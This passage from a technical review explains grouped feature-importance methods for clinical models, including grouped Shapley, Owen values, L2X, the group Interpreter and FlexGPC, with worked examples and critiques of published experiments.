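| Leave one group out | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |

Group 3 comes last on the first four scores. It comes first on the fifth because either of the first two groups can replace the other, but nothing can replace group 3. Treating the bottom row as a list of groups to drop would be dangerous. A hospital that dropped both groups with a score of zero would have no information about $U$, and its error couldn't fall below about 4, whereas the error with all the groups was about 0.2.

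Adding groups one at a time avoids this mistake. Au and colleagues' sequential procedure starts with the group that predicts best alone, then keeps adding whichever group improves prediction most until the gain is negligible. Over 100 random splits of the data, it started with group 1 in 46 and group 2 in 54. It always added group 3 next, which cut the error from 1.2 to 0.2. It went on to add the remaining group in only 15 splits. An analyst can see from this that $U$ matters most and that one group is enough to measure it.

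Au and colleagues prefer permutation when groups are nearly uncorrelated, because it takes less computation, and retraining when they are correlated. The choice is less clear for clinical software. Permuting one of two correlated groups, like using the marginal value function, creates patients who could not exist, and the model's errors on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real patients. Retraining is a good way to decide which data to collect, but it produces a different model from the one the hospital uses, so it is a less direct way to learn what the installed model relies on.

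### Group size, training and opposing effects

Large groups tend to score higher simply because they have more members. In another simulation from Au and colleagues, group 1 had six features, two of which affected the outcome, and group 2 had two features, one of which did. All three relevant features had equal effects. The grouped Shapley scores were about 1.1 and 0.55, in proportion to the number of relevant features in each group. Some researchers divide by group size because they prefer the smaller of two groups with equal scores. Here, that changes the scores to 0.18 and 0.27 and reverses the ranking, even though group 1 contains twice as much information.

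*GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting features from patient data, also corrects for group size. It averages each feature's absolute Shapley values over patients, then averages the results over the group's members. Two near-copies that score 2.5 each therefore get a group score of 2.5, below a lone feature that scores 3, even though the pair together moves predictions by 5. Averaging brings back the dilution that grouping was supposed to remove. It's a reasonable choice if every extra feature adds a burden, such as another blood draw, but not if the aim is to describe what drives the model's predictions.

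A group's score also depends on how easily the model learned from the group's features. Au and colleagues simulated three groups that affect the outcome through the same formula but differ in how strongly their features correlate with each other. All the methods gave the least correlated group the lowest score. In a random forest, its permutation scores averaged less than half those of the most correlated group. The forest had used features from the highly correlated group more often for the first split in its trees, including features with no effect on the outcome. The scores may have accurately reflected how the forest used the groups, but they misrepresented the process that generated the data.

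All the scores from Au and colleagues measure accuracy, so they require known outcomes. Another option is to measure how far a group moves the predictions. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models*, do this for models that add up a separate curve $f_j$ for each feature. Their score for a group is

$$I_G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Bigl|\sum_{j \in G} f_j(x_{tj})\Bigr|,$$

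the average size of the group's total contribution over $n$ patients. It requires no retraining, and the groups may overlap. When Bosschieter and colleagues gave the model two identical copies of a feature, each copy got half the importance and the pair got all of it. Adding pure noise features to a group leaves its score almost unchanged, so there is no need to correct for size.

The group score adds the members' contributions before taking the absolute value, so opposing effects cancel. In an example from Bosschieter and colleagues, age raises risk, medication lowers it, and older patients take more medication. In a simulation of this kind, $x$ and $z$ were highly correlated, and the outcome was positive when $x$ exceeded $z$. The pair scored lower than either feature alone, even though they were the model's only inputs and together determined the outcome. A low score can therefore mean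 that a group's members have strong effects that usually offset each other. Reporting the members' scores next to the group's would reveal this.

*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that doesn't require running the model again. For each patient, the method multiplies each feature's difference from its typical value by the prediction's difference from its typical value. If $N_G$ is the sum of these products over the group and all patients, and $D_G$ is the sum of their absolute values, the score is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + N_G/D_G)$. It is 1 if the group's features always rise and fall with the prediction, and 0 if they always move the opposite way. Two exact copies of a feature score the same as one, so duplicates don't inflate the score. However, it measures how consistently the features move with the prediction, not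 how much. Like conditional Shapley values, it can also be high for a feature that the model doesn't use.

### groupShapley for a single prediction

For one patient's prediction, an analyst can use groupShapley. If $\mathcal{G}$ is a partition of the features into $G$ groups, the score of group $g$ is

$$\phi_g = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{g\}} \frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\,\bigl(v(T \cup \{g\}) - v(T)\bigr),$$

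where $T$ is a set of groups, $|T|$ is the number of groups in it, and $v(T)$ treats all the features in those groups as known.

For $G$ groups, the sum has $2^{G-1}$ terms, while the formula for $M$ single features has $2^{M-1}$. Putting 50 features in five groups therefore means 16 terms instead of about 560 trillion. For eCARTv5's 97 features in six groups, there would be 32 terms. Each term still requires estimating the expected prediction given some of the features, and Jullum and colleagues warn that poor estimates can make Shapley values severely inaccurate.

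One demonstration of the method used 10,302 car insurance records with 23 features, grouped into personal information, track record and car. The model's average predicted chance of a claim was 27.3%. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowered the predicted risk, while the track record and, to a lesser extent, the car raised it. A clinician could read a deterioration score in the same way, with organ systems as the groups.

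An analyst could instead compute a Shapley value for every feature and add them up within each group. Jullum and colleagues prove that the result is the same if two conditions hold. The first is that the model is additive across groups, meaning that it is a sum of functions $f_g$ that each use only one group's features. The second is that the groups are independent of each other. Both methods then give

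$$\phi_g = f_g(x_g) - \mathbb{E}[f_g(X_g)],$$

which is how far the group's own part of the model is from its average.

Jullum and colleagues note that these conditions rarely hold in practice, so they simulated cases where the conditions fail. They generated ten normally distributed features, split them into three or five groups, and measured the average gap between the two methods' scores over 100 test cases. In linear models, stronger correlation between the features widened the gap. When they held the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups, a weak between-group correlation produced only a small gap. Adding products of two features from different groups did not widen the gap, even though such products break additivity.

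The last result makes sense because Shapley values split a two-feature interaction equally between its features. If the features are in different groups, each group gets the same half under either method. Au and colleagues derive a similar result for grouped Shapley importance, where a gap arises only from interactions that involve at least three features and cross a group boundary.

Jullum and colleagues found a large gap in a non-linear model with terms such as $ab + ab^2 + a^2b$ between features in different groups, even when all the features were independent. This result is harder to explain, because each term involves only two features, so exact calculations would give no gap. The likely cause is sampling error. The simulation estimated each expected prediction from 1,000 random draws, and a term like $ab^2$ varies a lot from draw to draw. The result is therefore weak evidence that pairwise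 interactions cause a gap.

### A 12-point example

When features are independent, a gap requires at least three of them. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises by 12 points only if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and that the value function treats an unknown feature as absent. Then $v$ is 12 for the full set and 0 for any smaller set. Whichever feature is added last gets all 12 points. Each feature is last in a third of the orderings, so the Shapley values are 4, 4 and 4.

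If features 1 and 2 form one group and feature 3 forms another, adding up the features' individual values gives 8 for the pair and 4 for feature 3. groupShapley treats each group as one player, and each group comes last in half of the orderings, so it assigns 6 to each.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, gives every feature a score while respecting the groups. It averages only over orderings in which members of a group arrive one after another. Here there are four: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. Feature 3 is last in two of them and the others are last in one each, so the values are 3, 3 and 6. In general, the Owen value of feature $i$ in group $g$ is

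$$\omega_i = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{g\}}\ \sum_{K \subseteq g \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(|g|-|K|-1)!}{|g|!}\,\bigl(v(T \cup K \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup K)\bigr).$$

The first fraction is the share of group orderings in which exactly the groups in $T$ come before $g$. The second is the share of orderings inside $g$ in which exactly the features in $K$ come before $i$. The members' Owen values always add up to their group's groupShapley score, as 3 and 3 add up to 6. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations* that the grouping also saves computation. With six groups, the sum for a feature in a group of 16 has about a million terms.

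Two other scores can be compared on the same example. Leave-one-out is the drop in output when one feature or group is missing and all the others are present. The Banzhaf value is the average contribution of a feature or group over all combinations of the others, with each combination weighted equally.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Group {1, 2} | Group {3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, summed within groups | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
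| groupShapley | – | – | – | 6 | 6 |
| Owen value | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out, applied to features or to groups | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Banzhaf value, applied to features or to groups | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Pure redundancy gives the same Shapley and Owen scores as the case where all three features are needed. If the three features are exact copies and the value function is conditional, any one of them is enough to reveal the full 12 points. The first feature to arrive then gets all the credit instead of the last, and every average stays the same. Correlation can therefore make the two methods differ even in a linear model. A reader also can't tell from scores of 6 and 6 whether the groups only work together or duplicate each other. Leave-one-out does separate these cases, because its scores are all 12 when the features are all needed and all 0 when they are copies.

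### The score depends on how the groups were drawn

For the same model and patient, feature 3's Owen value is 4 points if every feature is its own group, 6 if the other two form a group, and 3 if it shares a group with feature 2. Features 1 and 2 get a total of 6 points as one group but 8 as two separate groups, so a vendor could make respiratory features look more important by splitting them into two groups.

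The best split depends on what the groups stand for. If features 1 and 2 come from the same monitor, they are available or missing together. Losing the monitor removes the same 12 points as losing feature 3, so equal scores are reasonable. If they are separate tests that a clinician orders one at a time, it's reasonable to give each of the three features an equal share, so the pair gets 8 in total.

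Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer summing single-feature values, because the sums aren't proper Shapley values for the groups and take longer to compute. Near-duplicates provide a stronger argument against summing. In an example from Miroshnikov and colleagues, with numbers filled in, a model multiplies features 2 and 3, which are independent and both average 0. The product for one patient is 12. Feature 1 is an exact copy of feature 2 that the model doesn't use. With the conditional value function, the single-feature values are 2, 2 and 8, so the group {1, 2} gets 4 and feature 3 gets 8. Without the copy, features 2 and 3 would get 6 each, so adding it cuts the group's score by a third. groupShapley gives 6 and 6 with or without the copy. Because the groups are independent, it also gives 6 and 6 with the marginal value function.

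One practical advantage of summing is that moving a feature to another group changes only those two groups' totals, and the feature scores don't have to be recalculated. With groupShapley and the Owen value, any change to the partition requires recalculating the scores. It would be sensible for a hospital to fix its groups before anyone sees the scores, and to keep them fixed when it compares patients or versions of a model.

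### Choosing between indices

*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly et al., 2026) compares these scores as power indices, which in game theory measure how much each player influences an outcome. It concludes that no index is best for every purpose, partly because none has every desirable property. Shapley and Owen values always add up to the total that the players produce, but leave-one-out scores may not. In the 12-point example, the two groups' leave-one-out scores add up to 24. However, only leave-one-out is certain to match the effect of removing a feature.

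The mismatch can be severe for Shapley values. In one of Naudot and colleagues' examples, the output is 1 if only feature 1 is known or if only features 2 and 3 are known, and 0 otherwise. All three Shapley values are 0 because the positive and negative contributions cancel, yet removing feature 1 from the full set changes the output from 0 to 1. This can't happen if each added feature always raises the output, but clinical models contain some features that raise risk and others that lower it.

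The Owen value does not satisfy symmetry, the rule that features with identical roles get identical scores. That is why feature 3 gets twice as much credit as feature 1 or feature 2 in the example. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the groups are real. Naudot and colleagues advise grouping features only if they form a meaningful or practical unit. Their example is a fraud detector in which a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and the use of a VPN are all signs of a suspicious login. groupShapley is enough for a reader who only wants to know how much these signals mattered together. The Owen value also divides the group's credit among the three signals, so the reader can see which mattered most. Ordinary Shapley values are suitable if each signal is meaningful by itself.

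A group may also score high because its members have a strong joint effect, or because several of them are important individually. Single-feature values can help distinguish these explanations, but not conclusively, because they include shares of any joint effects.

In a toy disease classifier with symptoms such as fever, cough and fatigue, Naudot and colleagues found that Shapley and Owen values ranked the symptoms differently. They recommend checking what would change if a different index were used. If the top-ranked feature changes, the analyst should work out what each index measures before anyone acts on the ranking.

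## How can a model learn different groups for each patient?

The scores in the previous section require predefined groups. To group features separately for each patient, a model must learn a rule that turns one patient's values into a grouping. Methods that do this build on earlier methods that learn which features to select for each example.

### L2X selects features without grouping them

L2X is the method from *Learning to Explain*, in which Chen, Song and colleagues train a selector, which picks a set $S$ of $k$ features for each example, together with a predictor, which receives only those features. The mutual information that they want to raise, $I(X_S;Y)$, depends on $P(Y \mid X_S)$, the probability of each output $Y$ of the original model given the selected features. This is too hard to compute for a complex model, so the predictor learns an estimate $Q$. For any estimate,

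$$I(X_S;Y) = \mathbb{E}[\log P(Y \mid X_S)] + c \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\log Q(Y \mid X_S)] + c,$$

where $c$ doesn't depend on the selection, so raising the right-hand side improves the estimate and the selection at the same time. After training, an explanation takes a single pass through the selector, whereas the usual approximations of Shapley values run the original model thousands of times per example.

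In one test, the original model classified film reviews as positive or negative. Chen, Song and colleagues had L2X choose ten words from each review, blanked out the rest and ran the original model again. Its prediction stayed the same for 90.8% of reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the model on 84.4% of reviews, slightly more often than people who read whole reviews (83.3%). In another test, the model distinguished handwritten 3s from 8s. Four of the 49 patches in each image were enough to reproduce its prediction for 95.8% of images.

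Those patches are groups of pixels, but the researchers defined them in advance by laying the same grid over every image. L2X can choose among supplied groups, but it can't form them. Its output is a plain list, so if it selects creatinine, systolic pressure and lactate for a patient, the list doesn't show whether any of them act together. It also tends to hide redundancy. Once creatinine is on the list, eGFR adds almost nothing to the mutual information, so L2X tends to select a different feature next, and the clinician doesn't learn that eGFR would have done equally well in place of creatinine.

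*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) argues that methods that train a selector and a predictor together, including L2X, can encode predictions in their explanations. The selector receives every feature, so it could predict the outcome itself, then select sodium for patients it predicts will die and potassium for everyone else. The predictor would learn to infer the outcome from which feature was selected, and both networks would look accurate even if neither feature mattered. *From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) describes a remedy called REAL-X, which trains the predictor on random masks so that it can't learn such a code. The film review test also gives L2X some protection, because the original model was not trained with the selector.

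### How the group Interpreter forms groups

The group Interpreter, from Masoomi and colleagues, divides an example's $d$ features into $k$ groups that don't overlap and keeps the $m$ most important groups. It uses the two kinds of redundancy from the first section. Let $X$ stand for all the features and $Z$ for some summary of them. Feature $X_j$ has representation redundancy with respect to $Z$ if

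$$I(X_j; X \mid Z) = 0,$$

which means that once $Z$ is known, $X_j$ adds nothing about the inputs. It has relevant redundancy if

$$I(X_j; Y) \neq 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(X_j; Y \mid Z) = 0,$$

which means that $X_j$ is informative about the outcome by itself but adds nothing once $Z$ is known.

The summary $Z$ consists of one number per group, the sum of its members' values. For each example, a network produces a membership matrix $G$ with a row for each group and a column for each feature. Every column contains a single 1, which marks the feature's group, and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying $G$ by the features $x$ gives the group sums $z = Gx$, and multiplying by the transpose $G^\top$ gives every feature its group's sum:

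$$\hat{x} = G^\top G x.$$

A second network reads the sums and produces the selector $s$, a list with a 1 for each of the $m$ groups to keep and a 0 for the others. Replacing the sums of the other groups with 0 gives

$$\bar{x} = G^\top (Gx \odot s),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Both $G$ and $s$ use relaxed sampling during training.

Take an example with four features, $x = (2, 1, -1, 3)$, and groups $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$. The matrix is

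$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sums are $2 + 1 = 3$ and $-1 + 3 = 2$, so $z = (3, 2)$. Giving each feature its group's sum produces $\hat{x} = (3, 3, 2, 2)$. If the selector keeps only the first group, then $s = (1, 0)$ and $\bar{x} = (3, 3, 0, 0)$.

The method looks for the groups and selections that maximise

$$I(\hat{X}; X) + \lambda\, I(\bar{X}; Y).$$

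The first term rewards sums that preserve information about all the features. The second rewards the selected sums for preserving information about the outcome, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. As in L2X, lower bounds take the place of the mutual information. One further network, $Q_R$, tries to rebuild the original features from $\hat{x}$, and another, $Q_P$, predicts the outcome from $\bar{x}$. Training minimises

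$$\sum_i \|x_i - Q_R(\hat{x}_i)\|^2 \;-\; \lambda \sum_i p(y_i) \log Q_P(y_i \mid \bar{x}_i),$$

where $p(y_i)$ is 1 for a recorded outcome. The first part is the squared error in rebuilding the features. The second is small when the predictor gives the true outcome a high probability: it is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

### What it means for features to belong together in one patient

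The rebuilding error explains which features end up together. Suppose two features are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. If only their sum is known, the smallest possible average error in rebuilding the pair is $1 - \rho$. This error is 0.2 when the correlation is 0.8 and 1 when the features are independent. Over a population, the error is therefore lowest when strongly correlated features share a group.

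For a single patient, however, there is no correlation to measure, only a list of values. Suppose that $Q_R$ simply halves each sum. The three ways to split the example above into pairs then give these errors:

| Groups | Sums | Rebuilt features | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 3 and 2 | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 | 8.5 |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 1 and 4 | 0.5, 2, 0.5, 2 | 6.5 |
| {1, 4} and {2, 3} | 5 and 0 | 2.5, 0, 0, 2.5 | 2.5 |

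The last grouping does best because it pairs the features whose values are closest. This is useful if the population contains different types of patient and close values suggest that a patient belongs to a type in which those features vary together. But unrelated features can also have close values by chance. The definitions of redundancy use mutual information, which is an average over many examples, so they can't distinguish these two cases for a particular patient.

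### Opposite values cancel

Adding up the features in a group fails when they move in opposite directions. If the example were $(2, -2, -1, 3)$, the first group's sum would be 0, the same as if both features were 0. This can happen with creatinine and eGFR, since eGFR falls as creatinine rises. On a standardised scale, a patient with healthy kidneys might have values of −1 and 1, and a patient with failing kidneys 2 and −2. Both pairs add up to 0, so a kidney group would look the same in the two patients. In the formula above, a correlation of −0.8 gives a rebuilding error of 1.8 out of a possible 2, so minimising this error strongly favours keeping such features in separate groups.

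One of the four reviewers of Masoomi and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, raised this limitation, noting that gene expression data often contain positively and negatively correlated genes that arguably belong in the same group. The reviewer had found clustering by squared correlation, which ignores the sign, to be a surprisingly good alternative.

An analyst who knows the direction of each relationship can reverse the sign of eGFR before training. This is practical for a short list of laboratory tests, but much harder for hundreds of genes.

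### How many groups are enough

With fewer groups than features, many different patients share the same sums, so the sums always lose some information. Masoomi and colleagues ask how many groups are enough to preserve everything relevant to the outcome. They call a feature relevant if it is informative about the outcome, either alone or once some other features are known. If $r$ of the $d$ features are relevant, and $r$ is less than $d$, their theorem states that some grouping loses nothing about the outcome as long as

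$$k \geq r + 1.$$

Such a grouping is easy to find by giving each relevant feature its own group and putting all the irrelevant ones into one extra group. One reviewer called the theorem weak and possibly not useful, without giving a reason. A possible reason is that this grouping preserves the information by keeping each relevant feature separate. The theorem also doesn't show that fewer groups would be insufficient.

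Relevance is hard to establish in real data, so Masoomi and colleagues offer a version that counts only features correlated with the outcome, either alone or once other features are known. This version can miss relevant features. For example, if an outcome depends on the square of an independent feature that is symmetric around 0, the feature and the outcome are uncorrelated. The number of groups may then be too small for the theorem's guarantee to apply.

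The synthetic experiments show how far the theorem's count can be from the number needed in practice. Each dataset has four structured features and six noise features. The researchers combined three patterns of correlation with three rules for the outcome. Under rule 1, the outcome depends on the product $x_1x_3$; under rule 2, on the sum of the four squared features; and under rule 3, on a sum of four different functions, one for each feature. The table gives the number of groups the researchers report, with the theorem's count in brackets. This count assumes that features in different clusters are independent.

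| Correlated features | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 3 (5) | 3 (5) | 3 (5) |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 2 (3) | 3 (5) | 3 (5) |
| {1, 3, 4}, with 2 separate | 2 (4) | 3 (5) | 3 (5) |

With all these groups available to the predictor, accuracy was between 96.9% and 100%. The smaller numbers are consistent with the theorem, but they show that it specifies more groups than necessary. In all nine cases, the reported number equals the number of clusters that affect the outcome, plus one group for everything else. Counting clusters would therefore have been a better guide to the number of groups needed than counting features, but only because the features in each cluster were similar enough for their sum to replace them.

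### Tests on synthetic data

Each synthetic dataset had 100,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and Masoomi and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs. The group Interpreter recovered the planted groups with at least 99% accuracy. When it had to discard some groups, it kept the relevant ones every time, and its predictions were still 90.9% to 99.6% accurate.

One of these results looks too good. Under rule 1 with the clusters $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, the method reached 91% accuracy after keeping a single group, although the outcome depends on one feature from each cluster. If the clusters are independent and centred on 0, the sum of $\{1,2\}$ contains no information about whether $x_1x_3$ is positive, because the sign of $x_3$ is unknown. Even the sum of a group containing both relevant features would allow an accuracy of only about 75% if those features are normally distributed.

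The likely explanation is that the choice of group carries information, as *Have We Learned to Explain?* warns. The selector receives all the sums, so it could keep $\{1,2\}$ when the product is positive and $\{3,4\}$ when it is negative. A clinician who saw only the selected group would then miss half the evidence behind the prediction.

The most relevant test for instance-wise grouping uses a mixture of two patterns. Half of the examples, chosen at random, have the clusters $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, and the other half have $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. No single partition into pairs fits both halves. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the mixture and, under rule 1, for each pattern alone. SHAP is a widely used method for estimating Shapley values. INVASE is a successor to L2X that also determines how many features to keep for each example.

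| | {1, 2} and {3, 4}, rule 1 | {1, 3} and {2, 4}, rule 1 | Mixture, rule 1 | Mixture, rule 2 | Mixture, rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group Interpreter | 98.4 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 100 | 99.2 |
| L2X | 85 | 100 | 88 | 99.7 | 93 |
| SHAP | 70.3 | 100 | 89.2 | 94.4 | 95.4 |
| INVASE | 87.2 | 88.5 | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Lasso | 49 | 100 | 74 | 58 | 81 |
| Group lasso | 49 | 100 | 76 | 56 | 79 |
| OSCAR | 49 | 100 | 50 | 50.1 | 79.2 |

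The group Interpreter was the most accurate method on the mixture under all three rules. Its lead over L2X was largest under rule 1 (98.7% against 88%) and close to zero under rule 2.

Instance-wise groups may not have produced this lead. Under rule 1, every example had the clusters $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, so one global grouping would have been enough, yet the group Interpreter still beat L2X by 13.4 points. Its lead was smaller, at 10.7 points, in the mixture, where instance-wise grouping should help most.

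The second column also suggests that rule 1 was easier than it looks. Lasso is a linear method and can't compute a product, so its perfect score probably means nearly every example had the same outcome. When $x_1$ and $x_3$ rise and fall together, their product is almost always positive. In the mixture, a model that always predicted a positive outcome would then be right for about 75% of examples, close to the scores of lasso and group lasso. OSCAR's score of 50% doesn't fit this explanation.

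Accuracy measures grouping only indirectly. The outcome rule is the same in both halves of the mixture, so a good enough network could predict the outcome from the four features without forming any groups. Masoomi and colleagues report how well the method recovered the planted groups for the nine single patterns, but only accuracy for the mixture. Another reviewer asked for tests with parts of the model removed. The most informative such test would compare the group Interpreter with a copy that has to use the same matrix $G$ for every example.

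### Images

On image datasets, Masoomi and colleagues divided the pixels into two groups and kept one. They compared accuracy on handwritten 3s and 8s, on all ten digits, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

| | 3s and 8s | Ten digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Interpreter | 96.7 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| L2X | 97.1 | 80.5 | 96.0 |
| SHAP | 99.2 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| Lasso | 96.0 | 86.0 | 96.7 |
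| OSCAR | 95.6 | 90.9 | 95.0 |

Lasso, which uses the same pixels for every image, was the best method on clothing and nearly matched the group Interpreter on 3s and 8s. OSCAR, whose groups are also the same for every image, came within about one point of the group Interpreter on two datasets and scored slightly higher on the third. The group Interpreter beat L2X by a large margin only on the ten digits. These results give little reason to expect better predictions from instance-wise groups.

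Masoomi and colleagues rely more on how the explanations look. The pixels selected by the group Interpreter traced the shape of each digit and reflected differences in handwriting style, while those selected by L2X and SHAP were scattered. But training on the rebuilding error alone could produce the same tracing. With two groups, pixels with similar values belong together, so the bright pixels go in one group and the dark ones in the other. This grouping traces the shape of any digit but doesn't show which strokes distinguish a 3 from an 8.

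### Gene groups in smokers and non-smokers

The medical experiment used data from COPDGene, a study of people at risk of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Masoomi and colleagues trained the group Interpreter on 1,500 patients to predict smoking status from the activity of 439 genes, and tested it on another 407. The group Interpreter was the most accurate method, however many genes were selected. It also beat group lasso using gene groups taken from existing biological knowledge, although group lasso was also limited by being linear.

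The selected genes differed visibly between smokers and non-smokers. To interpret them, Masoomi and colleagues ranked the genes by how often the method selected them, separately for smokers and non-smokers, then checked whether known sets of immune-related genes were concentrated at the extremes of each ranking. They found 20 such sets among smokers and none among non-smokers at a false discovery rate of 10%, so about two of the 20 may be false positives.

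The non-smokers were probably former smokers. Wang, Masoomi and colleagues (2021), in *Improved prediction of smoking status via isoform-aware RNA-seq deep learning models*, analysed blood samples from the same study and describe the participants as current and former smokers. Everyone they included had smoked the equivalent of at least a pack a day for ten years, and about 35% still smoked. If the earlier experiment drew on the same participants, it compared current smokers with former smokers, not with people who had never smoked.

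The immune result is plausible, but it doesn't show that patients need different groups. Wang, Masoomi and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of more than 5,000 people that linked smoking to immune-related genes using one list of genes for everybody. The enrichment test also ranks genes one at a time, so it checks which genes the method selected, not how it grouped them.

One reviewer of Masoomi and colleagues' paper wanted to see genes that were correlated, and therefore grouped, in smokers but not in non-smokers. After reading the researchers' reply, the reviewer acknowledged misreading a figure but still saw no way to know whether the groups were "meaningful or useful". The meta-review recommended weak acceptance and listed the gene expression results among the remaining concerns.

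The group Interpreter trains its own classifier, so none of these experiments tests whether it can explain an existing model. Masoomi and colleagues leave that for future research.

### A few shared masks

Learning a separate grouping for every patient gives the network a lot to learn, and a small change in the training data could change the result. Sharing a limited set of options among patients can reduce this freedom. *Group-wise Feature Selection for Supervised Learning* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) trains a fixed number $K$ of masks and assigns each example to one of them, so the groups in its title are groups of examples, not of features. With $K = 1$, every example gets the same features. A method that can use all $2^d$ possible masks of $d$ features is fully instance-wise.

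In one synthetic test, the outcome depended on features 1 and 2 if feature 11 was negative, and on features 3 to 6 otherwise. Given two masks, the model kept features 1 and 2 in one, and features 3 to 6 and feature 11 in the other. An institution can easily review two lists of features, and each patient still gets the relevant one. However, the analyst has to choose the number of masks, $K$, and this test used the correct number.

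### FlexGPC: shared groups with patient-specific weights

Cheong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Individual Features*, apply a related idea to electronic health records. Their method, FlexGPC, learns one matrix $G$ for all patients. Each of its $k$ rows is a group, and each entry is a number from 0 to 1 that says how strongly a feature belongs to that group. A feature can therefore belong to several groups. For patient $i$, a selection network turns the record into a list of weights $s_{ij}$, one for each group, and the patient's mask is

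$$m_i = \max\Bigl(0,\ \min\bigl(1,\ \textstyle\sum_j s_{ij} G_j\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $G_j$ is group $j$. Multiplying each feature by its entry in the mask gives the input to the prediction model. Although the paper describes this as instance-wise feature grouping, only the weights vary between patients. In the terms of the first section, it is a global grouping with patient-specific scores, except that the groups overlap.

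The weights can be negative, as long as their absolute values add up to 1. A negative weight lets one group remove features that another group includes. Suppose the features are depression, pancreatic cancer, aneurysm and blood in the stool, in that order, and the groups are $(1,1,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,1)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$. Weights of 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3 give the mask $(1/3, 0, 1/3, 0)$, which keeps only depression and aneurysm. With only positive weights, any combination of these groups that included depression would also include pancreatic cancer.

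A preliminary stage trains the masks to resemble the records themselves. The main training stage then combines the prediction error with the error in rebuilding the record from the masked features, and adds penalties that favour short masks and distinct groups.

Cheong and colleagues used two collections of intensive care records and kept only patients with at least two admissions. This left 6,453 patients with 6,054 features in MIMIC-III and 12,293 patients with 3,353 features in eICU, mostly diagnoses and medications. The tasks were to predict the diagnoses at the next admission, measured by the share of them that appeared among the model's top 20 predictions, and to predict death, measured by AUROC. LSPIN is another method that selects features for each example, and Hi-BEHRT is a more elaborate model for health records. The second row is a version of FlexGPC that averages the groups equally,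 so every patient gets the same mask.

| | MIMIC-III, diagnoses | MIMIC-III, death | eICU, diagnoses | eICU, death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGPC | 0.646 | 0.945 | 0.896 | 0.740 |
| FlexGPC with equal weights | 0.589 | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.738 |
| Group Interpreter | 0.602 | 0.917 | 0.882 | 0.712 |
| LSPIN | 0.615 | 0.944 | 0.885 | 0.719 |
| INVASE | 0.571 | 0.872 | 0.900 | 0.731 |
| Hi-BEHRT | 0.631 | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.716 |

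FlexGPC beat the group Interpreter on all four tasks, but its lead over the best competitor was often tiny, and INVASE did slightly better on diagnoses in eICU. The first two rows best show what patient-specific explanations add. Letting the weights vary between patients clearly helped with diagnoses, and with predicting death in MIMIC-III, but made almost no difference to predicting death in eICU.

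The benefit also depended on how complete the records were. When 20% of the values in MIMIC-III were missing, the shared mask predicted death slightly better than the patient-specific masks (0.892 against 0.879). In eICU, the patient-specific masks did better with missing data, by 0.047 when 40% of values were missing.

FlexGPC identified the types of 1,937 pancreatic cells from 20,125 genes with an accuracy of 0.959. The group Interpreter's accuracy was only 0.747, although it performed well on the 439 preselected genes in COPDGene. It may work poorly with so many features and so few examples, but the comparison used Cheong and colleagues' adaptation of the method, with the same prediction network as FlexGPC.

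### Whether the explanations stay the same after retraining

A hospital that retrains its model would want patients to keep roughly the same explanations. To test this, Cheong and colleagues trained each method five times, ranked the features in each patient's mask, and counted how often two runs put the same feature at the same rank. For diagnoses in MIMIC-III, the two methods that use feature groups were more stable (FlexGPC scored 0.882 and the group Interpreter 0.835) than the two that select single features (INVASE scored 0.815 and LSPIN 0.809).

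The published formula inflates all of these scores because it also compares each run with itself. Without those comparisons, FlexGPC's score falls to about 0.85 and the group Interpreter's to 0.79, but the order of the methods stays the same. With the most random noise added to the inputs, however, FlexGPC scored just below the group Interpreter, at 0.795 against 0.799.

Some of FlexGPC's stability may come from the preliminary training stage. Masks that start out resembling the same patient's record are likely to resemble each other in every run, whether or not the model has learned which features matter. Cheong and colleagues also prove that changing one patient's data can change the masks only slightly, but the proof assumes that the groups change only slightly and leaves out any change in the selection network's weights.

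### Whether the groups are phenotypes

Cheong and colleagues propose that the learned groups can serve as phenotypes, which in this field are sets of diagnoses and other findings that characterise a type of patient. If so, a clinician could interpret a prediction using familiar conditions instead of thousands of codes.

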